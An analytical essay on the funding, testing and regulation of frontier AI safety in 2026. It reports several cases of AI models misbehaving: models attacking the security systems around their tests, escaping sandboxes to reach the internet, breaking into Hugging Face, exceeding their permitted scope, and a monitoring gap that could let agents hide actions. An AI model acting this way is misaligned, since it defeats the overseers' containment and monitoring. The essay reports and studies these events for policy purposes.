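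OpenAI's written statements are no more specific. In the August post it promised to keep investing "aggressively" in alignment research, and in October it claimed to be putting "significant resources" into keeping its models easy to monitor. It has given a figure only for the monitoring. Even Anthropic's estimate for a single week, uncertain as it is, gives outsiders more information about research.

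Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests largely because of research that OpenAI was already paying for before it shifted compute. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra's alignment the culmination of several long-running projects, including some that altered the earliest stage of training, and those projects must have begun well before July. It also acknowledged that its tests are less informative when a model can tell that it is being tested.

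### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. This happened less than a month after the large RL run restarted under the new security requirements. OpenAI contained the incident and says it used the pause to strengthen its defences.

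OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

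Together the August and September pauses took up about 25 of the third quarter's 92 days, although they did not cover exactly the same work. Since both pauses ended, OpenAI has continued to train its frontier models without live internet access, giving them stored copies of web pages to practise on instead. This should use little compute, but it makes training less like the work customers want the models to do.

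OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope. On 18 November, OpenAI said it was still holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

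Like the pause pledge in Anthropic's original policy, the hold gives managers who want to sell the model a reason to fund the repair. The most direct repair for a model that exceeds its authority is better alignment. But OpenAI can also train a replacement, and it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it could wait. OpenAI has not said publicly how much compute it used for the repair.

### Safety cases before training continues

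On 28 September, while the September pause was still on, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that would apply the same pressure earlier, during training. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument about the run's risks, backed by evidence. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

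The guidelines cover how OpenAI trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice president of research, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. These details come from 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, which also reported that OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice.

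Requiring approval before training can continue would fund different work from a monitoring overhead. Somebody has to check the training data, repair faulty tasks, attack the containment, and write both the case for continuing and the dissent. A team that wants its run approved has to find the staff and compute for this work. OpenAI also wants to make safety part of the performance reviews of the leaders responsible. Some of the work could also produce new knowledge, because the guidelines call for controlled experiments after a serious incident to find out how the misbehaviour arose.

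Like other gates, this one would do little for research on problems that no current run raises. Its effect also depends on what its reviewers accept. Giving each reviewer a veto makes the gate stricter than a majority vote would, but all the reviewers named in Wallstreetcn's account work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. In November OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be" reviewed with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board, wording that does not require either step.

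Training resumed three days after OpenAI published the guidelines. In its statements about the restart, as Asianet Newsable reported them, OpenAI cited the security tests, the repairs and the better monitoring and shutdown systems, but did not mention a completed safety case. By 18 November it listed safety cases among its new processes and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers.

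### The three dismissed researchers

Around the time training resumed, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They published a letter to the company's oversight bodies on 8 October. Two of them had worked on the resources the pauses were supposed to protect. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor.

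Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) added that, according to the letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

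OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and agreed with the researchers that keeping models easy to monitor needs an industry-wide commitment. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the full reply.

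Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI did not publish the evidence from its investigation. Korbak's technical worry doesn't depend on which is right, since OpenAI's own tests had found Astra harder to monitor than the model before it. The company lost three people who understood this problem while it was greatly expanding its use of monitoring, and more compute can't replace them quickly. According to the letter, the dismissals also made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. If so, OpenAI could get less safety research from its remaining staff even if no budget changes.

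Other safety staff had left earlier. In August, The Next Web relayed an Axios report that those who had left included OpenAI's head of ethics and several senior alignment staff. OpenAI has not published staff numbers that would show whether it replaced them.

### What had lasted by December

The monitoring continued and expanded after the pauses ended. It began as a condition for resuming training and became part of the cost of running frontier models, both inside the company and for most customers. To reclaim the compute used for monitoring, OpenAI would have to weaken a safeguard it has described publicly, although it could do so gradually.

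OpenAI can still miss things when it monitors more. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Finding such gaps is research, and in this case the monitoring budget did not fund it.

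OpenAI never published how much compute it moved to alignment research, so there is no baseline for judging whether the increase lasted. In August, safety work had priority in the move into secure environments, but OpenAI has not announced a lasting priority for chips.

On 30 November Altman and Brockman also wrote that stopping training had set OpenAI back competitively, and that the company had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said its decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

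Altman and Brockman proposed common capability thresholds, at each of which developers would show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. They wanted the test at the lowest threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model, which would give every developer a reason to pay for monitoring research. They left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds. They would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, a score that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes is hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

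## Government safety institutes in Britain and the United States

If developers adopted thresholds like those Altman and Brockman proposed, someone outside the companies would have to judge whether each company had met them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies that already test advanced models. The two governments set these bodies' budgets, and developers decide whether to let them test a model before its release.

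### Britain's £240 million

The British government set most of AISI's current budget in its June 2025 Spending Review, which fixed departments' budgets for several years. The government gave AISI £240 million of the £2 billion for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also funds most of Britain's public research.

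In research plans published that October, DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four. The £240 million therefore covers April 2026 to March 2030, and the annual budget of about £66 million that Mint mentioned alongside it is for the year before. The settlement cut AISI's annual budget by 9% from April 2026 and then kept it flat. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy as much as £57 million did in the first year.

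DSIT said in a footnote that the money was meant "to maintain current operations". Only two of the table's nine lines, AISI and Britain's payments to EU programmes, are lower for 2029/30 than for 2025/26. The budget for ARIA, which funds speculative science, more than doubles over the same period. DSIT calls its figures a guide and can move money between years, and from disappointing programmes to promising ones, so AISI's funding could rise or fall before 2030 without a new Spending Review.

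The extra money came from the Budget. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research, increasing its whole settlement by half. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, this would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* described the announcement as coming amid growing alarm over the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's budget, like the companies' spending on monitoring, grew after something had gone wrong, and the amount doesn't seem to have been based on the number of models AISI had to test.

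DSIT's table lists AISI's funding on a single line, without separating testing from research. The split matters because testing has to be done before a model launches, while research can usually wait. If developers release more models and the budget stays the same, AISI will have to test each one less thoroughly, test a smaller share of them, or take staff from research.

### Grants from the Alignment Project

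AISI also funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in July 2025. The project offers grants of up to £1 million, and can add cloud computing time, for work on keeping advanced AI systems doing what people intend. Topics range from mathematical theory to experiments on monitoring models. The fund's backers include the British government, Canada's AI safety institute, several charities, Amazon and Anthropic. OpenAI's $7.5 million for outside alignment research also went to the fund.

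A smaller programme funds work closer to current threats. AISI's Challenge Fund has £5 million for research on topics such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It awards up to £200,000 per project, so it could fund 25 projects if each received the maximum.

Grants like these suit long-term work, but they go much further on salaries than on chips. Anthropic spent about $14 million a week on safety compute in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate based on its 6% figure. At that rate, a £1 million grant would pay for less than a day.

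### Washington's requests and what Congress approved

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and gave it more responsibility for promoting American AI and for national security. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name that February. The American institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026).

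The often-quoted $10 million a year comes from Congress's spending agreement for the 2026 fiscal year, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026. The agreement's explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, assigned "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that to work through CAISI. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the grants company Granted AI, credits CAISI with the entire $55 million, which overstates its funding more than fivefold.

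Congress gave NIST as a whole far more than the administration wanted. NIST (2025) requested $831.9 million for the year, a cut of about $628 million. Doubleday reported in *Lawmakers boost funding for NIST after proposed cuts* that the agreement instead gave it about $1.8 billion, including over $542 million more than the request for research and services. Much of the increase went to projects that members of Congress had picked themselves. Without those, NIST's budget rose by only 2%, and its laboratories received slightly less than the year before, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a June 2026 presentation by two NIST directors, Gates and Szakal (2026).

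| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested | 2027, House version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
| All of NIST, without members' own projects | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |
| NIST laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| CAISI | not listed | 11.0 | 28.0 | not listed |

The administration requested $28 million for CAISI in the 2027 fiscal year, up from what NIST says is $11 million. NIST would have to find the extra $17 million while its laboratory budget fell by $115 million. The House version gives the laboratories slightly less than the administration requested, so even if the House agrees to the increase for CAISI, NIST will have to cut other programmes.

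Gates and Szakal write that CAISI would use the money to promote the adoption of American AI abroad, lead US testing of commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse advanced Chinese models, and assess how fast AI is progressing. Their list doesn't include research on whether models pursue the aims their makers intended, which is the main subject of the Alignment Project.

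In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits the spending, and appropriators still have to provide the money each year. In November AP was still reporting a budget of $10 million for CAISI, about an eighth of the British institute's.

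CAISI also has problems that more money wouldn't solve. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

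Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since a White House that wants a larger testing centre may also want to control what it publishes.

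### How testing before release works

The American procedure comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", the kind the government wants to see. The order therefore gave the lead to finance and security agencies rather than to CAISI.

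A developer whose model crosses the threshold can then offer the government up to 30 days of early access, but it may refuse. The 30 days end at the model's release according to CBS News, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that they end when the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. These dates differ when a release comes in stages, as in April, when Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before it became more widely available. If the period ends when partners get the model, the government's testers finish earlier, perhaps weeks before the public release.

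After the testing, the developer decides what to do about the findings. The order rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a finding can't legally stop a launch. If testers discovered on day 25 that a model could break into a power grid's control systems, the developer could postpone the release, train the model to refuse, limit it to vetted customers, or launch on time. The developer's own safety framework might require a delay, as OpenAI's did when the company thought Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The government's finding would then matter because the developer had already promised to act on such evidence.

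Testing can delay a release even if no one finds a problem. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. A company would lose little time if it gave the government access during its own final tests, but could lose a month if it waited until they were over.

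The administration had finished the framework by early August and invited companies to the White House to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration has kept the contents confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Publishing the findings could at least embarrass a company into delaying a release. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed anything about the release.

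Testing in Britain is also voluntary. AISI tests the most powerful models before release, according to AFP, but no British law requires a developer to hand over a model or wait for the results. A developer can therefore influence how much the testers learn by deciding when they get access and whether they see the final version. Testers also learn more about what a model can do if the developer switches off its safeguards during the tests.

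Testing before a public release also comes too late for some risks. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, so a government review in the last month before launch could not have prevented it. The American benchmark also measures hacking, so a model that was unusually good at deceiving its users but mediocre at hacking might never count as a covered model.

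In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would make reviews mandatory. According to MeriTalk, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the strength of the requirement would depend on whether the NSA had enough staff to finish reviews on time.

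### Flat budgets and frequent releases

Neither institute's budget depends on how many models it has to test. Suppose four developers each release a new model at regular intervals, and an institute spends its whole budget on testing them and none on research or grants. The table shows how much it could spend on each model.

| Invented example | Models a year | AISI, at £60 million | CAISI, at $10 million | CAISI, at $28 million |
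|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model every six months | 8 | £7.5 million | $1.3 million | $3.5 million |
| New model every three months | 16 | £3.8 million | $0.6 million | $1.8 million |
| New model every six weeks | 35 | £1.7 million | $0.3 million | $0.8 million |

If the interval between a developer's models shrank from six months to six weeks, CAISI would have less to spend on each model, even with the funding increase the administration requested. A full 30-day review would also take up about 70% of the six weeks.

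The institutes could limit testing to the most important releases and reuse much of their work. Once AISI has built a good test for biological knowledge, running it on another model costs far less than writing it did. But old tests can become too easy for newer models, and testing AI agents is becoming more laborious. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that checking only an agent's final result isn't enough. An agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, which testers would find only by checking every step.

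Budget schedules also make it hard to respond to surprises. In June 2026, Congress was still working on NIST's funding for the fiscal year beginning that October, and NIST was already preparing its request for the following year, which begins in October 2027. If new models keep arriving every six weeks, about eleven generations will be released between June 2026 and the start of that fiscal year. Nobody drafting the request could have known that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face a month later.

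Britain's multi-year settlement lets AISI promise researchers several years of work, whereas CAISI has to wait for Congress to fund it every year and has had trouble keeping a director. A stable budget can also help AISI keep people who know how to test models. A flat £60 million, though, leaves it little room to hire when testing suddenly takes more work. The government did add £120 million, but only sixteen months after the Spending Review.

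AISI's budget is also small compared with the spending of the industry it examines. AP's comparison puts it at about $80 million a year, which would cover Anthropic's safety compute for less than six weeks. Public testers can find a developer's mistakes without matching its spending, but they need enough chips to run long and repeated tests.

### Nvidia's gift of compute

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, pledged $50 million worth of compute a year for five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of the $250 million will support the country's wider research community, and part will go to Imperial College London and two new research labs: BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London. Researchers will get the computing time through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain.

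The annual amount of Nvidia's pledge equals more than half of AISI's regular budget. The pledge is for researchers across the country, although CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* described the institute as part of Britain's effort to lead in this field. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said AI capability and safety "must advance together". But the pledge sets an amount for each year, so it will not grow if capability advances faster.

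Researchers have strong reasons to accept the compute. Those at universities rarely have enough chips to deliberately train models to misbehave or to run hundreds of agents at once, and these experiments use up a research grant fastest. Five years is long enough to plan a doctorate or build a lab around. The promise is also much clearer than OpenAI's 2023 pledge, since Nvidia gave an annual value, a term and some of the recipients. If researchers receive only $10 million worth in the first year, they will be able to show that Nvidia has fallen short.

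The British government is also paying for its own compute. Its plans include a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the national pool of AI computing for researchers, according to Civil Service World. Nvidia's offer could add to this compute, but it could also make it easier for a future chancellor to decide that the public pool is large enough.

Nvidia earns money when people build more AI, so it has an interest in research that makes customers more confident about using agents. Such research may still be excellent. But a lab that concluded that companies should train fewer large models would be recommending something that would reduce its donor's sales, and might worry about what would happen when the five years ended. The gift could also leave researchers with software and habits that suit Nvidia's chips, making it harder to switch to another supplier. If the $250 million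 reflects the price customers would pay, the gift may cost Nvidia less than it is worth to the researchers.

Relying on one company also exposes researchers to its troubles. Huang resigned on 12 November, less than a month after making the pledge, during a scandal that drew scrutiny to Nvidia's chip sales to China. The company lost about $1 trillion in market value in the following days. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. The scandal had nothing to do with British research, but a new chief executive might have had less interest in the pledge.

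Britain has made a similar arrangement with the developers themselves. In the October package, HM Treasury gave £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it has little reason to criticise its donors. A gift of that size would be much harder to defend if it went to a body that tests those companies' models.

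The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body could take industry money without letting a company choose who examines it. That would be a better model for testing than direct gifts, although it would need funding that companies could not withdraw after an unwelcome report.

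Nvidia's compute will let British researchers run models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The researchers will still need the developer's permission to study the most capable systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

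## What laws and agreements require developers to spend on safety

Governments decide what their own testing bodies spend, but they let developers set their own safety budgets. None of the best-known laws and agreements on frontier AI sets a minimum for safety spending or requires developers to publish their safety spending. An agreement signed in Seoul and another drawn up by the European Union call for enough resources without defining how much is enough. State laws in California and Illinois and the White House Accord of September 2026 deal mainly with plans, controls and reports. Securities law required Anthropic to disclose its total compute spending in order to sell shares, but not how much of it went to safety.

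### "Sufficient" and "appropriate" resources

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and more joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to support their other promises by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", as quoted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*.

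The resources therefore only have to be enough to keep the other promises. The strictest of these, in the law firm Freshfields' summary, was not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so one with lenient thresholds would need few staff and little compute to stay below them. OpenAI signed within days of Jan Leike's complaint that his team had struggled to get compute. His complaint did not show a breach, because OpenAI could answer that it had enough resources for the risks it considered intolerable.

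Nobody is responsible for checking whether a signatory's resources are sufficient, and a company that falls short faces no penalty. Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments and was told that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). The article also cited a report that three of the four developers that had agreed in 2023 to let AISI test their models before release had not yet done so.

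Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a company's management bodies must ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk (large-scale harms from the most capable models) have suitable staff, money, information and compute. The chapter also calls for teams that test models to have enough compute for long tests and repeat runs.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the EU's AI Act binds every company that offers such models in the EU. Signatories use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and the Commission was due to gain the power in August 2026 to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

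The code requires a company to give its risk staff resources that suit the risks of its models, so in principle a developer that builds a more dangerous model should give them more. A fixed budget would not rise with the risk. The code sets no ratio or minimum, though, so it ties resources to risk only loosely. The AI Office could still learn a good deal by asking risk staff what compute they requested and what they received.

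### What California and Illinois can enforce

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, according to the official digest carried by CalMatters. Developers must also publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains that the attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, and BillTrack50 lists the maximum as $1 million. Anthropic spent an estimated $1 million on safety compute about every half day in the first half of 2026.

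Summaries of the law mention no spending requirement, but the requirement to "implement" a framework could make voluntary spending commitments binding. If a developer's framework committed a tenth of its research compute to safety, the developer would have to meet that commitment or risk a penalty, so leaving the figure out is legally safer.

Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it, which separates what the company promises from what the state can enforce. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the new framework weaker, and that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. California presumably can't enforce the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to ensure that the scaling policy has enough resources if that duty appears only in the policy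 itself.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires yearly audits by independent third parties. New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to be covered, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The strictest requirements in Illinois apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The audits start in January 2028. Auditors' full reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, the public will get redacted summaries, and only the attorney general can bring civil cases, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

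The auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law and its own framework. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* lists what that framework must describe, including how the developer sets risk thresholds, protects its models from theft and decides whether its safeguards are adequate before deployment. The closest requirement to one on resources is to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the developer does these things. A developer could probably comply by naming the officers in charge, without disclosing how many people or chips they have.

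Audits might still expose underfunding. If a framework promises to investigate every serious alert within an hour and the auditor finds hundreds of unread alerts, the developer will have to explain why. But the auditor would find only shortages that had already caused the developer to break a promise. A developer could stop funding research for later models and still comply.

The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away, but its ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework takes effect sooner, in January 2027. A developer that exaggerated its safety effort in such a statement could then be violating the law, but one that published nothing about its budget would not be.

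### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's four layers of controls and audits.

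Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems. It will "empower an internal team" to check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check them independently. A committee of independent board members will receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

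This costs companies money, and the Accord may push some of them to hire staff and run more monitoring. OpenAI's experience suggests that the compute alone can be expensive. But most of the money would go to monitoring current models. The first layer covers monitoring alignment, not research on how to improve it, and "empower" could mean a large budget or only a formal role.

The board committee may be the most useful part of the Accord for funding. Its members could ask the safety team what it had requested and compare the answer with the company's whole budget, which an outside auditor might never see. They could do this every quarter, which is how often OpenAI, for one, reassesses its compute. But the Accord doesn't require them to ask or to publish what they learn.

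The Accord also has little to make companies keep their commitments. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House did not directly answer AP's questions about how it would monitor the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

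Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told AP that the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the Accord lacks. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that both internal teams and hired evaluators can come under undue pressure. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a "significant positive step". The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, so the Accord's wording may matter more later.

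### Auditing a safety budget

If a law required developers to report how much compute they use for safety, an auditor could check some parts of the report much more easily than others.

| What the auditor has to establish | Useful records | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Chip inventories, cloud invoices, electricity bills | Idle chips, or chips of very different power counted alike |
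| How much each job used | Logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips | Missing jobs, especially on a partner's cloud |
| What each job was for | Project proposals, code and results | Labels chosen to improve the total |
| How to count dual-use research | A written rule that predates the jobs | A rule that changes from year to year |
| Whether safety staff got what they needed | Their requests for compute and managers' replies | Requests that staff never put in writing |

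Outside records help most with the first two rows. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites research finding that compute can be detected and measured, that monitoring chips could verify rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell training from inference. An auditor could therefore compare a developer's logs with those of its cloud suppliers. If 100,000 chips were available for a week, the recorded jobs and idle time should total 16.8 million chip-hours. A shortfall would mean some records were missing.

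The cloud provider can't tell what the training was for. Training a model to deceive its supervisors, to see whether they notice, uses the chips in much the same way as training it to write better code. To learn the purpose, the auditor needs the developer's own records, preferably a label with the project's name that staff attach to each job before it runs. A label added at the end of the year, after managers have seen the total, is much less reliable.

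The auditor could concentrate on jobs labeled as safety, because a law that rewarded a high safety share would tempt developers to mislabel other work. For example, a developer might report 100 of its 1,000 units of research compute as safety. If the auditor reviewed a random sample of those 100 units and found that a fifth had gone to product work, the share would fall from 10% to about 8%. This would take far less work than reviewing the other 900 units. The auditor, not the developer, should also choose which weeks to examine.

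Dual-use research would still cause arguments, because a rule like Anthropic's requires somebody to judge which side a project helps more. When Illinois debated its audits, TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that they would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reported. That objection would be stronger for dual-use research. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring two spending totals, one with all the dual-use work and one with none. Readers would then see how much depended on the judgement, and the auditor would only have to decide whether a project was dual-use.

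Auditors' access may be harder to settle than their method, because logs of a developer's jobs would show rivals when its next large training run began and how big it was. Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given even the embedded evaluators they invited in the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Illinois's arrangement, which gives officials a full report and the public a redacted one, would suit a budget audit fairly well, since the totals reveal much less than the logs.

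The auditor also needs to be free to report unwelcome results. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 framework for federal law, Anthropic proposed that every frontier developer hire at least one independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Anthropic also proposed civil penalties for false statements. It designed these rules for risk evaluations, but they would work just as well for compute audits.

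### What Amodei and Congress would add

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law on frontier developers. They would give regulators far more power than any existing law or agreement. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed firms would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company under a system modelled on bank supervision, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

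The other two principles bear more directly on resources. One is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days but extendable by the regulator, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, so safety researchers would have the company's best AI assistant while capability researchers used an older one. That could be a considerable advantage, since Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research by the company's own measure. But the rule would not require developers to give safety researchers the chips to run the new model, so a developer could comply by barely using it until the wait was over.

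Under the last principle, regulators would block developers from training or deploying models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved equivalently. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute. He would have a qualified agency such as CAISI, the renamed American testing centre, set the thresholds, but he suggested no values. Anthropic's original scaling policy had a similar condition, but here the regulator would decide whether the developer had met it. The agency would need a way to measure whether safety had improved enough, and that measure would largely determine which research developers paid for.

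Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of capability work. No existing law required this. Amodei presents such steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can reverse them.

Mowshowitz supports requiring risk reports and audits but doubts they would have much effect. He does not see how to specify a risk report that a company could not game, and he notes that the major developers already test their models before release. Amodei's proposal to let a regulator block a model would partly address these doubts, if the regulator had the staff and the will to use that power.

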